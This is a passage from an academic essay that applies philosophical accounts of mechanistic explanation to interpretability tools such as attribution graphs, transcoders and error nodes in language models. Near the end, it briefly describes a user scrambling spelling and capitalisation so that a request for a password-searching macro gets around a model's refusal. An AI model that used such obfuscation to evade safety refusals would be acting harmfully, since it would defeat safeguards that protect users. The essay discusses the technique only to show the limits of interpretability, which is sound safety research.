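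The finger equation is harder to dismiss, because moving faster really does cause the switch. Siegel and Craver discuss a similar case, in which Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps to explain why the balloon popped, because it describes how the gas's volume depends on its temperature. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact in mathematical form, and an answer has to mention the molecules. In the same way, the finger equation may explain why one person's fingers switched at a certain moment, but it does not explain why human fingers behave like this.

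The difference also affects which interventions a model can make predictions about. The finger equation predicts the effect of moving faster, but it has no variable that could represent cooling a nerve. A model whose variables map onto parts of the mechanism can predict both kinds of effect. Similarly, a second language model trained to copy a network's answers might predict the network's responses to most new prompts, but it would not predict the effect of suppressing a given direction in layer 12.

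This is the best argument for 3M, and it doesn't depend on how one defines explanation. Even someone who cares only about prediction should want to predict the effects of internal changes. Craver (2014) makes the stronger claim that a representation conveys explanatory information only when it describes the real structures responsible for the phenomenon.

### How much detail 3M asks for

Critics have objected that the mechanistic view requires models to include every detail. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, attributes two claims to Kaplan and Craver: models must satisfy 3M to explain, and they explain better as they include more relevant detail. Without the word "relevant", the second claim would imply that the best explanation of a heartbeat describes every molecule in the heart. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that he is committed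 to "the more details the better" and accepts that scientists often have good practical reasons to leave details out. Siegel and Craver add that 3M only separates models that give some information about the mechanism from models that give none.

Craver and Kaplan give a fuller answer in *Are More Details Better?* (2020), where they tie relevance to a contrast. They ask what explains a phenomenon P rather than some alternative P′. They define a complete explanation as one that includes all and only the factors relevant to that contrast (quoted by Kohar in *mechanistic explanatory texts*). They call this "Salmon-completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

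The Dallas prompt shows that the relevant details depend on the contrast. If the question is why the network answers "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", whatever represents Texas is relevant, but the parts that represent the request for a capital may make no difference, since both cities are state capitals. If the question is why it answers "Austin" rather than "Houston", those parts become relevant, and whatever represents Texas may make no difference, since both cities are in Texas.

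On this account, a pruned attribution graph with 55 nodes can be a better explanation than one with 236, provided the missing nodes make no difference to the contrast. But the pruning method ranks nodes by their influence on the output, so a feature that raises the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento" equally could rank near the top without helping to explain why one logit is higher than the other.

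A reply that relaxes the demand for detail also makes the 3M requirement easier to meet. If some correct information about the mechanism is enough, a model with one correct component and twenty invented ones meets it. Since a model can meet the requirement and still be mostly wrong, asking which of its parts map onto the mechanism is more useful than asking whether the whole model passes.

### What counts as a mapping

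Neither clause specifies when a variable "corresponds" to a component. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes that the original requirement may be too restrictive for today's computational neuroscience, because it seems to call for a fairly direct match between parts. An artificial network trained to recognise objects has no unit that matches a particular neuron in a monkey's brain. Yet such networks are among the leading models of the ventral visual pathway, the series of brain areas that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects.

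Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend these networks with a revised requirement, 3M++. Its two conditions are:

1. The model describes the brain at a level that leaves out much biological detail but is still "runnable". A researcher can give it an image and compute its response.
2. Researchers map the model to a brain by the same principles they use to map one individual's brain to another's.

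The second condition sets a non-arbitrary limit on how loose the mapping may be. Neurons in two monkeys do not match one to one, so researchers need some transformation to compare their recordings, such as predicting each neuron's activity in one animal from a weighted sum of the activity of neurons in the other. Cao and Yamins see no reason to demand a closer match between a monkey and a model than between two monkeys.

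In their work, the neural network is the model and the brain is the target, whereas a replacement model has the network as its target. The replacement easily meets the first condition because researchers can run it. The nearest equivalent of the second condition would require the replacement to match the original about as well as two networks with the same design but different random starting weights match each other. But neuroscientists accept differences between individuals because they want to understand monkeys in general. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular network contains a deceptive circuit has less reason to accept such differences.

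*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that 3M constrains computational descriptions without making them independent of the observer. A description that maps well onto a mechanism is apt, but that doesn't show that the mechanism has computational properties of its own. This matters little for most uses of a replacement model, because predicting the effect of an intervention requires only an apt description.

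### Causal abstraction

The clause on dependencies has a mathematical counterpart in the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory compares a detailed system $L$, such as a network, with a simpler one $H$, such as an algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The two systems match if

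$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set. In other words, a researcher who changes the network, runs it and translates the result ends up in the same place as one who makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and runs that.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 if it doesn't, sets $B_2$ the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

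Their hand-built network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1 in this example. Its first layer has the neurons

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

With $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$, the remaining layers compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1-d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1+d_2)\big),$$

and an output of 0 means "yes". The translation sets $B_1$ to 1 when $h_1 = h_2$, and $B_2$ to 1 when $h_3 = h_4$. To test it, a researcher can run the network on one input while giving $h_1$ and $h_2$ the values they had on another. This is an interchange intervention.

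| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Network | $B_1, B_2$ | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the other run | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

Both ordinary runs give "no", but the mixed run gives "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The network also has a middle layer with no counterpart in the algorithm, but this omission is harmless because the algorithm still predicts the effect of every intervention on the parts it describes.

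In trained networks, variables rarely map so neatly onto neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on this task, researchers could not find sets of neurons that corresponded to $B_1$ and $B_2$. They found the two variables only after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to directions rather than neurons. The method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that interchange interventions have the results the algorithm predicts. Its usual score is the share of new interventions whose results match those predictions.

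### Maps that fit any network

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
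- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to accommodate the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations at each layer still identify the input. An unrestricted map can recover the input from these activations, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select activations that lead to that output. The map itself then carries out the algorithm's computation, regardless of what the network does.

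Experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that this can happen in practice. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached over 80% accuracy on the task with two pairs, using a network with random weights. They also tested small language models from the Pythia family on a task with names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer should be "Juana". Their nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for this task perfectly with untrained models of every size they tried, even though an untrained model cannot have learned to keep track of who gave what to whom. With linear maps, the alignment came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

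If correspondence may rest on any map, the clause on dependencies excludes almost nothing. A researcher who claims that an algorithm maps onto a network also has to defend the choice of map.

One defence is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map failed on the new names, and they suggest that generalisation should be central to such analyses. The test is imperfect, because in their other experiments the maps worked on new data.

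Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, and are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such implementation gives a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help them predict this. The three cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as judging prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

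This reply is partly convincing, but restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one extra neuron that records the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

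Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is gender (−2 for "man", 2 for "woman") and the second is number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). If we replace the component of "the man" along the diagonal halfway between the two axes with that of "the woman", we get (0, 1), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". It looks as if the network uses gender to choose the verb's number, even though the gender neuron isn't connected to anything. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found features of this kind in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that correct behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

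### Both clauses applied to a replacement model

For a transcoder, the clause on variables requires each feature in an explanation to correspond to something that the original network computes and uses. A feature clearly labeled "Polish surnames" meets this condition only if the network has some state of its own, perhaps a direction in the MLP's output, that is present when the feature is active and that later layers respond to. If a researcher merges features into a supernode, the supernode must also correspond to something the network computes and uses. Whether features meet this condition is a separate empirical question.

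The clause on dependencies concerns the edges of the attribution graph. In the earlier example, a source feature with activation 2 had an edge of weight 1.8 to its target. The graph implies that halving the source's activation lowers the target's input by 0.9. For the edge to map onto the original network, halving the corresponding state there should reduce the network's activation along the target's encoder direction by about 0.9, with attention held fixed.

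The Dallas experiment offers evidence that one path meets both clauses. The network's answer changed, which suggests that the Texas feature corresponds to something the network uses and that the answer depends on it.

Cross-layer transcoders are a harder case, because they can replace a chain of steps with a direct connection, as on the Copenhagen prompt. This omission might be harmless, like the missing middle layer in the example with two pairs, because the shorter graph could still correctly predict the effects of changing the early features. But the graph has no node for the intermediate steps, so it cannot predict the effects of interrupting the network halfway. The direct connection may also be false if read literally, as a claim that no later MLP is involved.

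The theorem about unrestricted maps is less of a threat to transcoders than it first appears, because the map from a transcoder to a network is simple. Each feature has fixed encoder and decoder directions, and nobody trains the map to make a chosen algorithm fit. However, the transcoder itself may have millions of features. With that much capacity, it could learn its own way to produce the MLP's outputs. A close fit could then come from the transcoder's capacity rather than from a shared mechanism, much as an unrestricted map can create a fit by itself.

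Networks are also an unusual target for 3M because researchers already know every weight. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that in one sense we therefore have all the low-level causal facts about a network. Used as a model of itself, the network satisfies both clauses, since every variable corresponds to a component and every dependency to a causal relation. It also predicts the effect of any intervention exactly. But reading through its two billion weights would not teach anyone why it answered "Austin".

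In neuroscience, models often fail to meet 3M because researchers do not know enough about the brain. With a neural network, researchers start with a perfect mapping and give up some of it to get a model that a person can follow. They need a standard of intelligibility alongside 3M, because the full list of weights would always be the best model by 3M alone. They can also test the clause on dependencies unusually easily, by setting any activation in the original network to any value and comparing the effect with what an edge in the graph predicts.

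## Sketches, schemas and how-possibly models

An attribution graph may omit steps that the network takes or include steps that it does not take. *Plausibility versus richness in mechanistic models* (2013) argues that philosophers tend to conflate these two faults, and it distinguishes richness from plausibility. Richness is the amount of detail a model gives about the mechanism. Plausibility is the probability that the model correctly describes the mechanism's parts and operations.

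A model can have either quality without the other. But adding detail without adding evidence makes the model as a whole less likely to be true, because each added claim could be wrong. Suppose each edge in a graph has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A graph with three edges then has a probability of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ of being entirely right, and a graph with twelve edges has a probability of $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$.

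### How complete a description is

Phenomenological models, such as the equation for finger movements, are at the least complete end of the scale. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) calls them complete black boxes. An ideally complete description, at the other end, includes every part, property, activity and feature of organisation that bears on the phenomenon. Craver thinks scientists have few such descriptions, if any. They would be too unwieldy for prediction and would not enlighten anyone.

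Sketches and schemas lie in between. Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism schema as an abstract description that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. One of their examples is James Watson's diagram of how cells make proteins, in which an arrow labeled "transcription" leads from DNA to RNA and one labeled "translation" leads from RNA to protein. A biologist can supply the many steps it omits. A mechanism sketch also omits steps, including at least one that nobody can yet supply.

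A sketch and a schema can therefore look the same. For example, the diagram "city → state → capital" could describe how a network completes the Dallas prompt. If researchers can identify the features and weights behind each arrow, the diagram is a schema, and they may be able to fill it in again with Oakland, California and Sacramento. It is a sketch if they don't know what happens at the second arrow.

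Machamer and colleagues also distinguish abstraction from generality. Some RNA viruses make protein from RNA without any DNA. The diagram for these viruses, "RNA → protein", is as abstract as Watson's but applies to far fewer cases. Similarly, an attribution graph reduced to three supernodes still describes only one prompt.

### Filler terms

A question mark or an empty box in a diagram shows that something is unknown. Craver warns that some words, which he calls filler terms, can hide such a gap by seeming to describe what belongs there. His list includes "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". For example, explaining memory by saying that a brain area "encodes" events names an activity without describing it.

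Craver considers a filler term harmless if people openly treat it as a placeholder for future work, or if they can replace it with something their field already understands. Biologists who say that DNA "codes" for proteins, for example, can describe the chemistry behind the word. A filler term does harm when nobody can replace it and people have forgotten that it was provisional. "Encode" then stands for "some-process-we-know-not-what", and readers only think they understand. Arrows carry the same risk, because people can draw anything as boxes and arrows.

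The result of the test depends on where researchers in a field stop looking for a deeper explanation, which Machamer and colleagues call "bottoming out". Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and rarely ask about the quantum physics of a chemical bond. Williams and colleagues point out that one explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. In interpretability, a natural place to stop is the arithmetic of weights and activations, which researchers can inspect in full.

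In the statement "the Texas feature activates the Austin feature", the word "activates" passes the test when it describes the replacement model, because it abbreviates the calculation of an edge weight. It may fail when it describes the original network, where MLP neurons have to turn a state for Texas into a state for Austin and the graph doesn't describe how. Researchers use the replacement's vocabulary to talk about the original, so they can easily slip from the harmless use to the harmful one.

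### How well supported a description is

Craver illustrates the second scale with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, the working parts of a slide rule. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so a person can multiply by laying two lengths end to end. To multiply 2 by 3, one slides the second stick until its 1 lines up with the 2 on the first, and then reads the number opposite its 3:

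$$\log_{10} 2 + \log_{10} 3 \approx 0.301 + 0.477 = 0.778 \approx \log_{10} 6.$$

The sticks give the right answer, and the description of how they work has no gaps. But the description doesn't explain how most people multiply, because most people don't use this method.

Craver distinguishes three degrees of support:

- **How-possibly models** are loosely constrained conjectures about the mechanism. Their authors may not know whether the parts exist, or whether they could do what the model requires. For example, a programmer can simulate part of the visual system in the language LISP without believing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations.
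- **How-plausibly models** are more or less consistent with what researchers know about the parts, their activities and their organisation.
- **How-actually models** describe the parts, activities and organisation that in fact produce the phenomenon.

The last definition involves truth as well as evidence. A conjecture may be true before anyone tests it, and a well-supported model may later prove false. Researchers who call a model how-actually are judging that the evidence is good enough, and new findings can overturn that judgement.

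To move a model along this scale, Craver recommends first describing the phenomenon more fully. Two mechanisms may produce the same behaviour in normal conditions but respond differently when something blocks or alters that behaviour, or they may differ in by-products that serve no function. For 234 × 567, the sticks give roughly 133,000. A person with pencil and paper can get 132,678, but takes much longer than for 2 × 3 and may forget to carry a digit. Williams and colleagues draw on Craver and Darden's *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013) when they recommend behavioural evidence to interpretability researchers. Craver also asks whether independent methods detect the same parts and whether researchers can use those parts to change other things. He develops these criteria in *Explaining the Brain* (2007).

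Machamer and colleagues describe a case in which the more complete account was the wrong one. In the early 1950s, biologists did not know how cells put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. Watson proposed in 1954 that RNA contains a row of holes, each shaped by the bases around it. Different amino acids would fit into different holes, and neighbours would then bond to form the protein. A year earlier, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik had drawn a diagram that showed the energy source for the process and the particles where it takes place, but no step that could put the amino acids in order.

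Watson's account covered the crucial step and fitted the evidence that RNA was involved, but it soon failed. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and this RNA turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differs greatly, so it was unlikely to have the variety of holes that their different proteins would require. Zamecnik's diagram was less complete because it had a serious gap, but it was right about the energy source and the location, so choosing between the two by completeness would have been a mistake.

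### Two readings of "how-possibly"

Philosophers also disagree about what a how-possibly explanation is for. *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson, 2018) traces the idea to William Dray's work of 1957. Carl Hempel held that an explanation derives an event from laws and earlier conditions. Dray replied that people sometimes ask for an explanation because an event seemed impossible, and that an explanation of the event then only needs to "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened" to be complete.

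Robert Brandon gave the term a different meaning in 1990. He listed five kinds of evidence for an ideal explanation of a trait as an adaptation:

1. Selection acted on the trait.
2. There was an ecological reason for the selection.
3. The trait is heritable.
4. The population had a suitable structure.
5. Biologists know which form of the trait is ancestral.

An explanation with only part of this evidence shows how the trait could have evolved. On this reading, a how-possibly explanation is a how-actually explanation that still lacks confirmation. Pearson notes that most of the examples David Resnik later discussed were incomplete in another way, because they left out explanatory factors. So "incomplete" has referred to both weak evidence and missing detail.

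The rival reading treats a how-possibly explanation as a claim about what is possible, with a value of its own. Pearson describes how Patrick Forber (2010) distinguishes global from local how-possibly explanations. A global explanation is complete once a formal model, not tied to any particular population, shows that some outcome, such as the frequency of a gene, is consistent with certain assumptions. A local explanation is a speculation about the history of a particular population.

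Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, gives both kinds the same form:

$$\Diamond\,(p \text{ because } q),$$

which means "it is possible that $p$ because $q$". A how-actually explanation has the same form without the diamond. The two claims need different evidence. Someone who has watched a slide rule at work has excellent evidence that a person could get a product with one, but no evidence that a particular accountant did.

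Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, in *Modeling the Possible*, observe that mechanists such as Craver mainly treat how-possibly models as steps towards how-actually ones, and so neglect models of possibilities that were never realised. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, finds surprisingly little agreement on how to distinguish how-possibly from how-actually explanations. Her example is the striped vegetation of some dry regions, which simple simulations can imitate. According to Verreault-Julien, she argues that some highly idealised models may be closer to how-actually explanations than models with more causal detail. If so, a model can become better supported without becoming more complete.

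The choice of reading affects what a replacement model can establish. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any network could answer the Dallas prompt without first representing Texas. A replacement model that does so shows that it is possible, even if the original network works differently. But most researchers who draw attribution graphs want to know what a particular network did, and Brandon's reading is the relevant one for them.

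Claims about possibility also need to specify the kind of possibility. Verreault-Julien points out that logical possibility is too easy to satisfy, since even Kipling's tale of how the camel got its hump has the form of an explanation. For an attribution graph, "possible" could mean at least three things:

- **Consistent with what researchers know about the network.** This is easiest to satisfy when they know little. As Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, notes, it seems to make ignorance a source of value.
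- **Achievable by some network of the same design.** A graph from a cross-layer transcoder may fail this condition if read literally, because no single MLP neuron writes to several layers.
- **Achievable by this network, with its present weights, on this prompt.** In a deterministic network only one computation meets this condition, so the claim amounts to a how-actually explanation.

An untested graph may be possible only in the first, weakest sense. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when scientists use machine learning on observational data with many indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms generally fit the data almost equally well. Neither successful prediction nor a coherent story is then enough to show that they have found the right mechanism.

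Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a model may accurately represent both a phenomenon and its supposed cause, yet offer only a how-possibly explanation. For example, if a network's Texas state is only a by-product, it is true that the network gives its answer ($p$) and that it has a Texas state ($q$), but false that $p$ because $q$.

### Link uncertainty

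Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* extends this discussion to neural networks, starting from a much simpler model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a board to represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, so a coin with eight neighbours moves if six are different but stays if five are. The process repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

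The model shows that individual preferences alone could segregate a city, without institutional racism. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers also need evidence that such preferences influenced where people moved. Sullivan reports that limited evidence of this kind appeared only many years later. She calls the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty".

Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits understanding more than opacity does, and compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. The first recognises skin cancer in photographs, and its link is fairly strong because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The second, "deep patient", predicts diseases from medical records but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that routine screening had made the frequency of tests uninformative,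 which suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The third, whose link Sullivan considers the weakest, predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although the network also used cues such as grooming.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan overstates how much such networks explain. Jensen regards them as phenomenological models with a sound basis in data, but holds that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the patterns the networks find, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty".

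For a replacement model, link uncertainty is doubt about whether its features and edges correspond to anything in the original network. Jensen's description suits an attribution graph less well than it would suit a second network that only copies the original's answers. The graph represents a proposed mechanism, and the doubt is whether that mechanism is the right one.

If Sullivan is right, sparser features and clearer labels make a replacement model easier to read but do not by themselves strengthen the evidence linking it to the original network. They can help indirectly, because researchers can derive more definite predictions from a clear graph and test them.

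### Four imagined graphs

Suppose that a network completes the Dallas prompt in a way that nobody yet knows. It forms one state for Texas and another for the request for a capital, and a late MLP layer combines them to produce "Austin". Four teams study the network and draw these graphs:

| Graph | Proposed mechanism | Completeness | Evidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Dallas" activates Texas; an error node marks an unknown step; "Austin" follows | Sketch with a marked gap | Strong: replacing Texas with California in the original gives "Sacramento", and a second method finds the same Texas state | Yes, as far as it goes |
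| B | "Dallas" leads to "geographical processing", which leads to "Austin" | Sketch with a hidden gap | None | Too vague to judge |
| C | "Dallas" and "capital" together activate a memorised pair, Dallas–Austin | Nearly complete | Weak: it matches the network's answers, but nobody has intervened on the original | No |
| D | Texas and the request for a capital combine to give "Austin", with every feature and edge specified | Nearly complete | Strong: interventions on the original confirm each step | Yes |

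Graph C looks more finished than graph A, but it predicts the network's behavior less well. C implies that removing the Texas state should leave the answer unchanged, when in fact removing it disrupts the answer, as A predicts. Graph A does not show how the request for a capital enters the computation, so it cannot predict the effect of suppressing that request, but its error node shows roughly where the missing step is.

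An experiment that removed the Texas state would rule out C as an account of this network. C could still be a good how-possibly explanation in the second sense, because some other network might well answer from a memorised pair. Hardly any experiment, however, could count against "geographical processing" in graph B. Researchers would have to replace this filler term with a more specific claim before they could gather evidence for the graph. The two scales are distinct, but a model needs some detail before anyone can test it.

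Suppose that nobody has yet intervened on the network. Graphs C and D then fall at the same point on both scales, because both are nearly complete and the only support for either is that it matches the network's answers. A reader could study both graphs closely and still not know which is right.

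## Error nodes, frozen attention and other gaps in the explanation

Most attribution graphs are mechanism sketches, because they omit steps that nobody can yet supply. Researchers mark some of these omissions with error nodes and measure how much influence passes through those nodes. Other omissions do not appear in the graph, and the usual scores do not count them.

### Error nodes as question marks

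An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers know its exact value, its layer and position, and how strongly it affects every later feature. But they don't know what it represents, and because it has no incoming edges, they can't trace how the network computed it.

An error node is a fairly harmless placeholder by Craver's test for filler terms, because nobody would mistake the word "error" for an explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that they include error nodes to see more precisely how incomplete their explanations are.

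However, because error nodes have no incoming edges, the graph wrongly represents the missing computation as independent of everything earlier in the network, even though it correctly shows how much is missing. In the earlier toy graph, suppose every edge is positive and the logit is 10, with 6 from feature A, 1 from the token and 3 from the second error node. If a researcher removes the token, A loses 80% of its input. If A's activation falls in proportion, A contributes 1.2, so the graph predicts a logit of 1.2 + 3 = 4.2. This is 42% of the original logit, which is exactly the errors' share of the influence. But the original MLPs computed the unreconstructed parts from inputs that also depended on the token, so those parts would probably change too.

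Researchers can mark other gaps in the same way. Mazur and colleagues cannot practically trace every feature in their image generator back to its sources, so they group the untraced ones into "truncation-error" nodes, which keep the totals correct. By contrast, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists only tokens, active features and output logits as the nodes of its graphs for Gemma 3 4B. Without error nodes, a reader cannot see where the transcoders' errors enter the computation.

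### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens, as opposed to errors. Zhuo and colleagues give formulas for both. Let $A_{v,u}$ be the rescaled edge from node $u$ to node $v$, let $B_{t,u}$ be the total influence of $u$ on the logit $t$, and let $E$ be the set of token nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logit that starts at the tokens:

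$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}.$$

The completeness score looks at each node separately. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that does not come from error nodes, then

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

The sums cover only nodes that receive inputs, namely the features and the logit, and the logit has a weight of one.

In the toy graph, the replacement score is the token's total influence, 0.58. For completeness, feature A gets 0.8 of its input from the token and has a weight of 0.6. The logit gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of its input from A and the token. The score is therefore

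$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.7}{0.6 + 1} = \frac{1.18}{1.6} \approx 0.74.$$

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. It counts the edge from A to the logit in full, even though some of A's input comes from an error node.

| Source | Network and replacement | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
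| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, PLTs | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with their selection rule | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The networks and prompts differ between papers, so only scores from the same paper are directly comparable. In the 18-layer model, the CLT has a much higher replacement score than the PLTs but almost the same completeness score. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, suggest that this is because the CLT's paths are shorter (2.3 steps on average, compared with 3.7) and so have fewer chances to pass through an error node. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each step avoids errors at the rate given by the completeness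 score, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the reported values.

Most of the CLT's advantage on this score therefore seems to come from having fewer steps. If the original network takes some of the steps that the CLT skips, as it may on the Copenhagen prompt, the score rises because the graph omits part of the mechanism.

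A replacement score can also be perfect without any gain in understanding. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from a network's own MLP neurons and point out that the score reaches 1.0 if they keep all of them, because nothing has to be reconstructed. But the graph then consists of neurons that are hard to interpret.

The replacement score does not always improve when the replacement model matches the network's outputs better. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated the attribution-graph method in 2025, fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to reproduce its next-token probabilities. The divergence from GPT-2's probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

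### What the errors contain

Researchers often call the part of a network that their tools fail to capture "dark matter". Shi and colleagues warn that the term covers three different quantities that are not interchangeable: the unexplained share of the activations, the share of a graph's influence that comes from error nodes, and the share of prompts for which researchers find no satisfying explanation. For example, the CLT for the 18-layer model missed only 11.5% of the variation in the MLP outputs, but 39% of the influence in its graphs came from error nodes.

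Most of the evidence about the structure of these errors comes from sparse autoencoders, so it may not carry over fully to transcoders. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues tried to predict an autoencoder's error from its input activation using only a linear formula. Averaged over coordinates, the formula explained 15–72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar formula explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared size. Larger autoencoders also tended to make large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

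These errors are therefore partly systematic, which suggests researchers could give error nodes some incoming edges. The linear shortcut in a skip transcoder does something similar. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that these shortcuts reduced reconstruction error in GPT-2 but did not improve replacement scores. They suspect the shortcut also passes on errors from earlier layers. If so, part of what it accounts for in one layer traces back to unexplained error in an earlier one.

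Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,\hat d^{\,-0.317},$$

where $\hat d$ is the number of features in the autoencoder. This gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is an extrapolation, and that nobody has proved that other methods could not go below it. For CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues fitted a formula without a floor, in which doubling the number of features per layer reduces the error by about 11%. At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features, far beyond the range they tested.

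In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text left smaller errors than general-purpose ones, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. Some of the error that general-purpose autoencoders leave may therefore consist of ordinary features they had no room to learn.

A small unexplained share of the variance can still be important. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a network's concept vectors into two components. One component, closely tied to words the network might produce, made up only 6–7% of the variance. When Gurnee's team swapped this component between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

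Errors also tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports for sparse autoencoders. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user scrambled the spelling and capitalisation of a request for an office macro that searches for passwords. The network refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. People who try to get around a network's safeguards often use unusual text like this, so the method may be least informative about some of the cases that matter most for safety.

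### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what attention heads move, but it does not explain where they look.

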